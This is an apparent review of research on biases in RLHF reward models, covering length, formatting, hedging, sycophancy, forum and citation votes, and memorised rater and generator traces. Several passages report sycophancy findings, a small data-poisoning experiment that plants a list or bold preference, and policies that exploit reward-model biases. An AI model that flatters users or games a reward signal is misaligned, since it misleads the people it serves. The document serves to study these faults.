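The measured correlations were 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. A legitimate preference for longer answers could therefore account for nearly all of the correlation on Stack, but not for all of it on the other two. The estimate assumes that the differences between answers follow a normal distribution and that the policy's answers vary as the training pairs do, and neither assumption is exactly true. It may also overstate how much of the correlation is legitimate, since some of the raters' preference for longer answers may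 have been a mistake.

Singhal and colleagues also found a difference between Stack and WebGPT when they discarded training pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70 to 61.9 per cent, but simulated annotators still preferred the answers of the policy trained with it to those of the standard policy, even though they were shorter, at 148 tokens instead of 257. On WebGPT, accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely above chance. Without length, the reward model learned almost nothing from WebGPT's human ratings, though the smaller dataset may explain part of the fall.

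Whether length counts as spurious also depends on what else the reward model can measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if it adds no information about the true reward once the other features are known. By that definition, length is relevant for a model that can't measure how informative an answer is, but becomes spurious once the model can.

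### Lists, bold type and emojis

Besides length, Zhang and colleagues studied six patterns: bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. In the Arena votes, 38.8 per cent of preferred answers contained a list, compared with 31.7 per cent of the others. For bold type, the shares were 7.6 and 4.5 per cent. The gap for bold type was much wider when GPT-4 judged the answers. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers with GPT-4's own, bold type appeared in 42.8 per cent of the answers GPT-4 preferred and 16.8 per cent of the others.

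These shares don't measure how much judges like bold type, because the answers in a pair usually come from different models. If the stronger model uses more bold, bold will appear more often in winning answers whatever the judge thinks of it.

To avoid this problem, the researchers collected 200 answers containing each pattern, removed the pattern, and had GPT-4 and several open models compare the two versions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the version with the pattern, counting each tie as half a win. FsfairX is an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. OffsetBias is the same model after further training on data meant to remove other biases. ArmoRM scores several qualities separately and then combines the scores.

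| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |

Zhang and colleagues treat a judge as unbiased if it chooses each version 50 per cent of the time. By that standard, FsfairX also has a strong bias against emojis, since it chose the version with them only 15 per cent of the time, although the paper lists emojis as an exception. The further training that produced OffsetBias reduced the preference for bold and increased the preference for lists.

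The 50 per cent standard is questionable for some patterns. Removing a link takes away information the reader might want. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people also chose the structured version about nine times in ten, so a reward model that gave lists no advantage would not match their preferences. Zhang and colleagues didn't show their pairs to people, so the table doesn't show which of these preferences people share.

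Their next experiment shows how little data it takes to create a preference for lists or bold type. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers by several models, and removed every answer containing the pattern being tested. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had the pattern and the rejected response was the same text without it. A reward model trained without these additions favoured lists in 51 per cent of test pairs. Adding about 100 pairs, or 0.14 per cent of the data, raised this to 71.5 per cent, and adding about 500 pairs, or 0.7 per cent, raised it to 77.5 per cent. For bold type, adding 0.7 per cent raised the figure from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

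This small number of pairs is enough partly because the pattern was removed from the rest of the data, so no other pairs counteract them. The response with the pattern wins in every added pair, so raising the pattern's weight always lowers the loss. In ordinary data, some answers with lists lose, and those pairs limit the weight. The experiment is therefore a better model of a rare feature, such as an emoji or an uncommon phrase, than of lists in general.

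The researchers then trained policies against the biased reward models. In one experiment, all the policies used more lists and bold type than their starting model, even the one whose reward model had received no added pairs. Adding pairs with bold type made the policy use bold even more. The increase was larger when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score during training than when it learned from one fixed set.

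The main runs of this kind added 0.7 per cent bold pairs and 1.4 per cent list pairs, about 2 per cent in total. Two further runs added less than 1 per cent each, one with 0.35 per cent bold pairs and the other with 0.7 per cent list pairs. The paper reports that training amplified the patterns across these runs, but its text gives no separate figures for the two smaller amounts. The evidence that under 1 per cent of the data can bias a reward model is therefore stronger than the evidence about how far the bias then spreads to a policy.

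### Confident and agreeable answers

Reward models can favour a confident tone over a correct answer. Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to factual and reasoning questions. When only the correct answer had the phrase, the accuracy of the five reward models they tested fell by 22.6 per cent on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, although the hedged version misleads the reader less. Some preference for directness is reasonable, because a judge who can see that an answer is right has no use for the hedge, but it is a fault when it leads a model to score a wrong answer above a right one.

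Agreement with the user is a harder case, because raters reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crd-workers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression on these comparisons correctly predicted the workers' choices for 71.3 per cent of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first. No feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the workers also rewarded truthfulness.

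The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, scored persuasive answers that agreed with the user above bare corrections 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the answers that agreed, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower almost half the time. Crowd-workers also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

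These workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their errors show that people can be persuaded by a well-argued falsehood, not that they like being agreed with. The answers that agreed with the misconceptions were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a reward model to select them from 4,096 samples.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question how strongly raters prefer agreement. They had a language model grade how far each response agreed with a claim the user had made, and whether the claim was valid. The share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this gap came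 from claims that deserved agreement. The researchers conclude that human feedback teaches flattery only in particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions.

The averages are small partly because so many pairs were tied. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Even a weak preference in the labels can lead to a strong one in the reward model. On WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7 per cent of the time, yet the reward model came to rely heavily on length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the related point that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model to favour agreement everywhere.

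Length can be measured without reading the prompt, but agreement can't. The reply "Yes, you can take the two together" agrees with a patient who believes two drugs are safe to combine and contradicts one who believes they aren't, and whether it is a good reply depends on the drugs. To distinguish helpful agreement from sycophancy, a reward model has to identify what the user believes and whether it is true. This may be why Fein and colleagues could reduce the effect of length by removing a single direction from the models' internal states, but had limited success with sycophancy using the same technique.

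An agreeable tone is also different from agreement on the facts. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to validate the user's view and echo their wording, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time. The four reward models chose it slightly less often, while general-purpose language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, chose it 75 to 85 per cent of the time. The people in this experiment hadn't written the opinions that the answers praised.

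Chatbot Arena voters usually wrote the request themselves. When the user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, the response Arena voters preferred was the more agreeable of the two more often than the less agreeable, by 23.4 percentage points. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowd-workers judged as if they had written the request, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The three datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the voter's role. But the pattern is what one would expect if people are more forgiving of bad advice when it takes their side.

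## Votes from online communities as training labels

Forum votes gave researchers millions of comparison pairs before any chatbot had enough users to supply them. Training a reward model first on votes and then on a smaller set of ratings began at Anthropic with *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). Votes cost almost nothing because forum members cast them for their own reasons, many of which have little to do with the quality of a reply.

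### How votes become pairs

Askell and colleagues took questions from Stack Exchange and gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote count received a score of −1. For each question, the researchers sampled two answers with different scores and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, which gave 5.8 million training pairs. The rounding discards small differences in votes. For instance, five and ten upvotes both give a score of 3, so two such answers never form a pair unless the asker accepted one of them.

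For Reddit, they took pairs of comment threads that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as preferred. This produced another 1.1 million pairs. Each comment included its author's alias, so the model could learn whose comments usually get more upvotes. Neither rule accounted for when a reply was posted.

Pretraining on these pairs, together with pairs made from reverted vandalism on Wikipedia, helped large models learn from fewer ratings, even on tasks that look nothing like a forum, such as judging summaries. But some of what the models learned from the votes hindered them later.

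Askell and colleagues got better results by replacing each pair of ranked replies with two new pairs than by training the model on which reply the forum preferred. The first new pair contains two copies of the preferred reply, one labelled "good" and the other "bad", and the model has to score the "good" copy higher. The second contains two copies of the rejected reply, labelled the same way, and the model has to score the "bad" copy higher. This raised average accuracy by about 5 per cent when the final training used 500 rated pairs, and by about 2 per cent when it used 5,000. Their explanation is that a forum's ranking may conflict with the one the model needs later, so the model has to unlearn it.

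An experiment tested this idea on 676 meaningless symbols with an arbitrary ranking. The more the ranking used for pretraining was scrambled, the less the pretraining helped, and with enough scrambling it made the results worse. The relabelled pairs worked about as well as a moderately scrambled ranking. However, the relabelled pairs don't prevent shortcuts. The two copies in a pair have the same length, but a model can still learn that "good" usually goes with long replies.

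Pretraining on the preference loss alone helped when there were few rated pairs, but with more of them the model ended up worse than one with no such pretraining. The problem disappeared when the researchers also trained the model to predict the words of the preferred reply. They suspect that the preference loss by itself teaches trivial features, such as the length of the text or how often certain words occur. Another possibility is that training only on votes makes the model lose some of its knowledge of language, and that predicting text preserves it.

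### What a vote records besides quality

A reply's vote count depends on how many people see it as well as on what they think of it. Suppose 1,000 people read a reply posted within an hour of the question and 5 per cent upvote it, while 100 people read a reply posted the next day and 20 per cent upvote it. The first reply gets 50 votes and the second gets 20, although readers were four times as likely to upvote the second.

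A comment's earlier votes also affect how people vote on it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured this effect in *Social influence bias* (2013), a randomised experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments at random, so any later difference between the groups had to come from the manipulation rather than the comments themselves. According to MIT News, comments with an artificially favourable rating were 32 per cent more likely to get a positive vote from the next viewer. Their average rating ended up 25 per cent higher.

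Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further downvotes, but corrective upvotes from other users outweighed the downvotes. The herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. It came partly from more people voting, not only from people changing their minds. The site may also be unusual, and the sociologist Duncan Watts asked whether its positive bias was a general feature of social feedback.

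An effect of 25 per cent is enough to reverse the order of many pairs of replies with similar vote counts. If two replies would have ended with 100 and 110 votes, a lucky early upvote for the first could raise its total to 125. The effect would reverse far fewer pairs in which one reply has twice as many votes as the other.

The reward model's input includes neither the early votes nor the number of readers. These create a spurious feature when they are correlated with something in the text, and otherwise only add noise to the labels. For example, a one-line joke takes seconds to write and read, so it may collect its first votes while someone else is still typing a careful answer. Those votes then attract more votes (herding), which increases its lead. In that case the reward model learns to favour one-line jokes, partly because readers enjoyed them and partly because they arrived early.

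A poster's standing can have a similar effect. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) analysed 11 million Reddit posts from 100 subreddits and estimated what raises the odds of a score in the top quarter for that subreddit and month. After allowing for content and timing, it found that newcomers had about 6 per cent lower odds, which would reduce a 25 per cent chance of a high score to about 24 per cent. If the baking subreddit's regulars have a similarly small advantage, it will make their joke about Kevin only slightly more common in winning replies. The joke could still become a useful predictor if members vote for the joke itself.

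Wording had larger effects. Posts that invited a broad discussion had 43 per cent higher odds than narrow requests for help, which would raise a 25 per cent chance to about 32 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation in readability had a similar effect. Posts full of questions had about 30 per cent lower odds, and tentative language also reduced a post's chances. These estimates assume that the researchers accounted for everything that affects both the wording and the votes. They also concern posts, which are the prompts in most vote-derived datasets, and may not hold for replies, where a question may be what the person needs.

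Humour, agreement and local norms, unlike exposure and herding, affect what people think of the text itself. The subreddit AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, while the History subreddit discusses similar questions without enforcing such rules. A long answer with citations may therefore do well in AskHistorians but seem excessive in History. The votes may accurately record what each community likes, but a chatbot's users belong to neither.

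### A filter for posting time

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), built from 18 subreddits, includes a pair of comments only if the one with the higher score (1 plus upvotes minus downvotes) was posted later. This filter is meant to remove the advantage of early replies. The later comment had less time to collect votes, so its lead can't come from having been visible for longer. Pairs in which the older comment scored higher are discarded because the extra time might explain its lead. One line in the dataset's description states the rule backwards, but the explanation and the data fields make the intention clear.

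The description includes a pair from a cooking subreddit, where someone with about 10 pounds of raspberries asks how to separate them into individual seeds. One comment suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that loosens the tissue of citrus fruit. The other explains that raspberry stains fade within weeks and hopes an unnamed woman gets nice photos of the stains on her dress. A copy of the description on DagsHub, a site that hosts datasets, lists scores of 340 for the Pectinex comment and 166 for the one about stains. The Pectinex comment was posted two seconds later and scored higher, so the filter keeps the pair and marks that comment as preferred.

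That label is sensible, and a difference of two seconds rules out exposure time as an explanation. But if the Pectinex comment had appeared three seconds sooner, the filter would have dropped the pair, even though both comments would have had almost the same time to collect votes. The comment about stains scored 166, which is high for a comment that doesn't help with the seeds. If someone had posted a dull but workable method earlier and scored 40, the filter would have kept that pair too and labelled the comment about stains as the preferred response.

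The filter thus removes the votes that an older comment gathers by being older. It doesn't remove votes cast because a comment is charming, because voters agree with it, or because they recognise its author. It doesn't fully correct for exposure either, because a later comment may arrive just as the thread becomes popular. Herding works against the later comment while its score is lower, but a lucky early upvote can help it overtake. The SHP researchers warn that public scores influence voters, so a model trained on SHP may not predict what people would choose if they voted independently. They also warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

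The filter can also create an artefact. In every pair it keeps, the preferred comment is the later one, so any feature of the text that suggests a comment was posted later, such as the opening "As others have said", predicts the label. Length may be another such feature, since long comments take longer to write.

In an invented example, the longer of two comments is the later one in 70 per cent of pairs, voters don't care about length, and the earlier comment wins 60 per cent of the time because more people see it. Before filtering, the longer comment wins 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 46 per cent of pairs. The filter keeps only the 40 per cent of pairs in which the later comment wins, and the longer comment wins 0.28 / 0.40, or 70 per cent, of those. The filter has turned a small bias against length into a much larger bias in its favour. Whatever the size of the earlier comment's advantage,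 if voters don't care about length, the longer comment wins in the filtered data exactly as often as it was the later comment in the unfiltered data. Keeping only pairs posted at almost the same time, whichever comment won, would avoid this but would leave far fewer pairs.

Other selection rules deal with weak or repetitive labels. SHP requires each comment to have a score of at least 2 and excludes comments by moderators and by the person who asked. Experiments with SHP also showed that training on fewer pairs could work better. On the cooking subreddit, a model trained only on pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs per post, was more accurate on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5. A wide margin makes an accidental win less likely, but it doesn't show why people voted as they did, and a comment can win by that much because it is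 funny.

### What different forums teach

If votes taught a reward model only the habits of one forum, the model should be of little use elsewhere. The SHP description gives some support to this view, since it advises developers to test a model on the subreddits it was trained on because a model trained on cooking questions does poorly on questions about cars.

WorldPM's comparison of sources suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and also on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone. They then tested the models on collections of pairs from outside these forums. PPE-Human consists of Chatbot Arena votes, while PPE-Objective contains correct and incorrect answers to questions with a checkable solution. GPT-4 supplied most of the labels for RMB, with human checks.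 RewardBench and RM-Bench both cover chat, safety and reasoning or coding. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly, with the existing reward model ArmoRM for comparison.

| Test | Stack Exchange | Mathematics site only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
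| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The model trained on votes from the mathematics site did nearly as well as the one trained on all of Stack Exchange, and slightly better on Chatbot Arena votes. Voters on that site have strong habits of their own, but a preference for tidy notation or short proofs wouldn't help a model choose between two answers about holiday plans, so the model must have learned something from the mathematics votes that also applies to ordinary chat.

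A reward model that does well across communities may have learned a spurious feature they share rather than quality. If mathematicians and Chatbot Arena voters both tend to prefer the longer answer, a model that learned only to favour length would predict both groups' votes better. PPE-Objective and the tests that plant errors in otherwise good answers are better evidence, since favouring length helps little on them. The language model that Wang and colleagues started from had already been trained on text about most subjects, so the votes may have taught it mainly to use that knowledge to judge replies.

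This makes the two findings easier to reconcile. Votes on car questions reflect what that subreddit's members like, including local habits that a model trained on cooking votes cannot learn. The WorldPM tests mostly ask which of two answers is better by some wider standard. Local habits can therefore make up a large part of what votes record while something more general still transfers. The models also differ. Those in the SHP work had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on at most about 57,000 pairs from any one subreddit.

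In the table, Stack Exchange scored 15 points higher than Quora on RewardBench and 17 points higher than Reddit on RMB. Wang and colleagues attribute these gaps to differences in data quality. Subject matter may explain part of them, since Stack Exchange and the tests both have many questions about programming and mathematics. Timing could also contribute, because people find old Stack Exchange answers through search engines for years, which gives late answers a chance to catch up in votes, whereas most Reddit threads go quiet within days. The comparison doesn't separate these causes.

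### Giving the model the name of the community

Telling the reward model which community voted is a more direct way to measure local preferences. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits in five subject areas. They used SHP's timing rule, required the winner to have at least twice the loser's votes, and dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. They then trained two reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2, one with the subreddit's name in front of each question and one without it.

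| Subject area | Accuracy without the name (%) | Accuracy with the name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 |

The gains are small, from 0.1 to 1.2 points. Both replies in a pair come from the same subreddit, so a bonus for everything posted there would cancel out. The subreddit's name can help only by changing how the model compares the two replies. Most of the model's ability to predict the votes did not depend on knowing who had cast them.

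The communities may still have quite different preferences, because the subreddit can often be guessed from the question, and then the name adds nothing. Kumar and colleagues trained policies with and without the name, and found that the policy with the name had a greater advantage on questions whose subreddit was hard to guess from the text. A reward model without the name may therefore still recognise the community from the question and apply local preferences. This is worse for a developer who wants a general-purpose score, because deleting the name from the data won't remove those preferences.

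The differences were larger in the experiments with policies. GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in a particular subreddit. In 55 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the subject area, it chose the answer from the policy that was given the subreddit's name. When the researchers gave that policy the name of a random subreddit from the same area instead, its answers beat those produced with the correct name in only 41 per cent of comparisons in politics and 48 per cent in finance. Differences in values between subreddits would explain why politics was affected most.

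People who judged answers for eight of the subreddits also preferred the policy with the subreddit name, by 46.5 to 37.1 per cent, with the rest tied. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6 to 27.6 per cent. These judges were predicting what a community would like, and 42 per cent of them were new to the subreddit they judged. Tone or vocabulary can also make an answer look right for a community, even if the answer doesn't reflect what members value.

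The data also lack the most informative comparison, which would be votes from two communities on the same two replies. Kumar and colleagues illustrate their method with two groups that prefer different answers to a question about immigration, but in their dataset each community votes on replies written for its own threads. Some of the differences between communities may therefore come from what people post there rather than how they vote.

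### When better prediction of karma gives a worse policy

Karma is Reddit's name for the points people earn from votes. In *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026), a reward model learned to predict these points from about 400,000 comments in 14,000 communities. The labels apply to single comments, not to pairs. A comment counts as rewarded if its score is at least 40 per cent of the score of the comment it replies to. This adjusts for community size, but oddly, a reply with 2 points under a comment with 5 counts as rewarded, while a reply with 700 points under a comment with 2,000 does not.

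Scott and Roberts trained two versions of a reward model with 1 billion parameters. One received only the conversation, while the other also received the subreddit's name and the date and time of posting. The version with this metadata was better at predicting which comments would be rewarding. Its F1 score, which combines the share of rewarding comments a model finds with the share of comments it labels rewarding that really are, was 0.752, compared with 0.717 without metadata. It scored a random rewarding comment above a random unrewarding one with probability 0.772, compared with 0.750 without metadata. The version without metadata classified 70.8 per cent of comments correctly.

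Scott and Roberts then used each reward model to train policies. Training with the reward model that used metadata, which was the better predictor, made the 1-billion-parameter version of the language model Falcon worse on three of four measures. Its toxicity score rose from 0.058 to 0.100, and its sycophancy score rose from 0.482 to 0.593. Training with the reward model without metadata lowered these scores to 0.041 and 0.383. They conclude that subreddit and time are shortcuts that let the reward model predict votes without learning what makes a reply suit its context.

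The way KARMA labels comments may explain part of this more simply. Because KARMA classifies comments one at a time, a bonus for an entire subreddit or a busy hour doesn't cancel out as it does in ComPO. If 60 per cent of comments in one subreddit meet the threshold and 40 per cent in another, the subreddit's name alone improves the predictions. But every response a policy could give to a given prompt gets the same bonus, so the policy can't learn from it which response is better, and better prediction need not help. This doesn't explain why Falcon got worse. One possible reason is that ordinary chat prompts have no subreddit or posting time, so a reward model trained with both has to score unfamiliar kinds of input.

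The result also rests on only two small policies. The other, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, did worse with metadata than without it on humour and stereotypes, but better on toxicity and slightly better on sycophancy.

The figures in KARMA only partly support its most far-reaching claim, that factuality fell in every condition, even when the policies trained on ordinary chat prompts and Reddit data entered only through the reward model. Scott and Roberts infer that the votes themselves reward something at odds with accuracy. All six policies trained on chat prompts did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Of the six trained on Reddit conversations, three did worse, but the three Pythia models did better. Two of those three, with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, scored −5.435 and −5.436 after starting from −17.5 and −23.2. Such close agreement between models of very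 different sizes suggests that something other than their knowledge of facts was affecting the scores.

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell for all twelve trained policies, but by no more than 0.01 for those trained on chat prompts and 0.03 for those trained on Reddit. Scott and Roberts take these small drops as evidence that the policies hadn't simply lost knowledge. To attribute the lower TruthfulQA scores to the votes, they would also need to compare a policy trained in the same way with a reward model not trained on Reddit data, because the reinforcement learning itself might have lowered the scores.

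The benefits are just as uncertain. On a test of recognising humour, all the policies scored between 0.50 and 0.54 after training, barely better than guessing if half the texts are jokes. The largest policy had 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might have abilities that let it satisfy the same reward model in a better way. KARMA shows that accuracy on held-out votes can be a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness. It gives much weaker evidence about how training on Reddit votes would affect a large modern chatbot.

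### Citations as votes

Citations can also serve as researchers' votes on one another's work. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024. They matched the papers in each pair by field and year, and marked the one with significantly more citations as preferred. They trained language models to reason about both papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates and choose one paper.

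This approach compares papers of about the same age, whichever wins, whereas SHP's filter keeps only pairs in which the later item wins. The preferred paper therefore isn't always the later one. Matching by field removes another large distortion, because a typical paper in one discipline may collect several times as many citations as a typical paper in another.

A year is still a wide window. A paper from January 2024 had almost a year longer to collect citations than one from that December, and the model's input includes both dates, so it can learn to use the difference. A field as broad as computer science includes topics that thousands of people work on and others that interest a few dozen, so a mediocre paper on a fashionable topic may easily get more citations than an excellent one on a neglected topic. Matching also doesn't remove the advantage of well-known authors or the tendency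 of researchers to cite what others already cite, which resembles herding on a forum. The abstract doesn't name the authors, but a model can learn which topics and phrases are typical of prominent groups.

One of the model's explanations shows how a model can judge a paper by its topic instead of its merit. When comparing a paper on an optimisation algorithm with one on generating training data, it correctly chose the first, partly on the grounds that optimisation algorithms last longer than data pipelines. This is a reasonable basis for predicting citations, but it would apply equally to a poor paper on optimisation.

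Training raised the forecasting accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. A model had to choose the right paper in both orders to be counted correct, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training data, the model scored 83.1 per cent, which makes it unlikely that it was mainly recalling papers it already knew to be famous. Older Qwen2.5 models did less well on the new papers, however. The accuracy of the largest, with 32 billion parameters, fell from 81.5 to 73.9 per cent, so some of what it had learned may have been specific to the topics of earlier years.

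Tong and colleagues report that the improvement also holds in further controlled comparisons and for other measures of a community's response. These measures also reflect attention, so the model may still be predicting attention rather than quality. This matters more when the model serves as a reward. Tong and colleagues used it to compare new research ideas in a tournament and trained a policy to propose ideas that win. Researchers have usually tested an idea before publishing it, so a paper's citations partly reflect whether the idea worked. But the policy only has to write a title and an abstract, so it can raise its reward by choosing a popular topic and describing it well, whether or not the idea would work.

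## Traces of the generators, the raters and the recruitment

Developers who collect ratings choose which language models write the responses, which people judge them and how to recruit those people. Each choice can leave a pattern in the labels. The wording of responses and prompts can reveal the generator (the model that wrote a response) and facts about the rater, even though the reward model receives neither directly.

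### Measuring what a reward model memorises

Some choices are predictable from the rest of the dataset, while a reward model gets others right only if it has trained on them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separate the two with a measure called counterfactual memorisation (CM):

CM = TM − TG

Training memorisation (TM) is the average probability that reward models trained on a pair assign to the rater's actual choice. Testing generalisation (TG) is the same average for reward models not trained on that pair.

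To estimate both averages, the researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data, with each pair in 20 of the subsets. Suppose a user asks whether to lend his brother money, and prefers a one-line answer to a detailed one. The 20 models that trained on this pair give his choice an average probability of 0.88, and the other five give it an average of 0.30. The pair's CM is the difference, 0.58, so the models had to memorise this choice. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.93 has a CM of 0.02, but so does a pair with averages of 0.12 and 0.10, which the models get wrong whether or not they trained on it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore also analyse TM and TG separately.

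Each TG comes from five models, so the values for single pairs are rough. If the probabilities vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of five has a standard error of about 0.09. The researchers also left out all of a user's pairs together, so that a model could not learn that user's tastes from other conversations. CM therefore measures the effect of training on everything the user rated, not just on one pair. The researchers consider this a minor problem because CM varies much more within users than between them.

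They applied the method to two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM has about 1,400 users in 38 countries. In the first turn of a conversation, the user sees up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models and scores each from 1 to 100. The model with the highest score then writes both responses in every later turn. They used an English-language subset of Community Alignment, with about 770 users in India and the United States who picked the best of four responses by a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. PRISM gave them 57,900 pairs and the Community Alignment subset gave them 137,000.

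All the reward models started from the small model Llama 3.2 1B, and the researchers trained them for three passes through the data so that they could study memorisation. Accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one pass, at 65 per cent on PRISM and 72 per cent on Community Alignment, and was down to 63 and 69 per cent after three. A developer who stops after one pass should therefore expect less memorisation. A reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions, but nobody has repeated it with the much larger models that developers now use.

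To find out what made a choice predictable, Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair using the datasets' own metadata and 84 automatically scored features, such as length, politeness and whether a response refuses the request. They trained a small neural network to predict TM, TG and CM from this description, then calculated Shapley values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the individual features. The features accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in CM on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment. The Shapley values show which features are associated with memorisation, but not that the reward models used them, because the researchers didn't test the effect of changing any feature.

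### Which model wrote the response

The strongest predictor of memorisation on PRISM depends on the method. Generator identity made the largest average contribution to the predicted CM, at 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the margin between the user's two scores and 0.20 for length and complexity. On its own, however, generator identity predicted only 2 per cent of the variation in CM, while the margin predicted 21 per cent, so identity matters mainly in combination with other features.

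The reward models clearly favoured some generators over others. They usually failed to predict a favoured generator's losses on unseen pairs, but did much better on pairs they had trained on. For example, suppose generator A's responses beat generator B's in 70 per cent of pairs, and a reward model can recognise A's style but can't judge the content. Its best prediction is a probability of 0.7 for A's response in every pair. On unseen pairs, the actual choice then gets 0.7 when A wins and 0.3 when B wins. If training raises both to 0.9, CM is 0.2 for A's wins and 0.6 for B's, because the model has learned a rule that favours A and has to memorise the exceptions.

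A reward model that scored responses only on quality could produce much of the same pattern. If A usually writes better answers, such a model would also score A higher on unseen pairs and give B's wins a low probability, whether those wins came from unusual taste or a misclick. The 84 features describe how a response is written, not whether it is correct, so the regression can't fully separate a generator's style from the quality of its answers. The reward models also ranked the 21 generators in largely the same order as the users did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.81 to 0.85 (1 means the same order).

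Recognising which generator wrote an answer can improve a reward model's predictions on PRISM when the generator's style is correlated with quality. Length can help in the same way when a reward model can't check the citations in a legal answer. These cues become a problem when that correlation no longer holds. A policy trained to get high scores could copy a stronger generator's headings and stock phrases without matching its accuracy, and a new generator that writes like a weaker one could get low scores for good answers.

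At most about a third of PRISM's pairs come from later turns, where the same model wrote both responses. The reward models did worse on these pairs, even after training on them. Verhoeven and colleagues see this as a sign that the models could no longer use generator identity as a clue. But two responses from the same model are also likely to be more alike, which makes choosing between them harder for any judge.

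### Who judged, and when they joined

The responses in Community Alignment all come from one generator, so they contain no differences between generators. In this dataset, information about the raters made the second-largest contribution to the predicted CM, after the margin. Most of this effect came from raters with no education beyond secondary school. On unseen pairs, the reward models predicted these raters' choices much less well than those of other raters.

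This group differed from other users most clearly in how the dataset's makers had recruited them. They made up about 14 per cent of the subset, and roughly nine in ten came from a second recruitment wave, which the makers had added to include more people with less education. Almost everyone else came from the first wave. The group's prompts didn't differ from those of other users in English proficiency or topic. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised a trace of the recruitment.

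The data can hardly separate the effect of the wave from that of education, because the two coincide almost completely. Only about 2 per cent of the users, perhaps 15 people, had this level of education and came from the first wave. If the second wave had different instructions or pay, or used another recruitment platform, the difference in the labels could be an artefact. If people with less schooling want different answers from a chatbot, the labels correctly record their preferences, and the reward models predict those preferences poorly because most of the training data comes from graduates.

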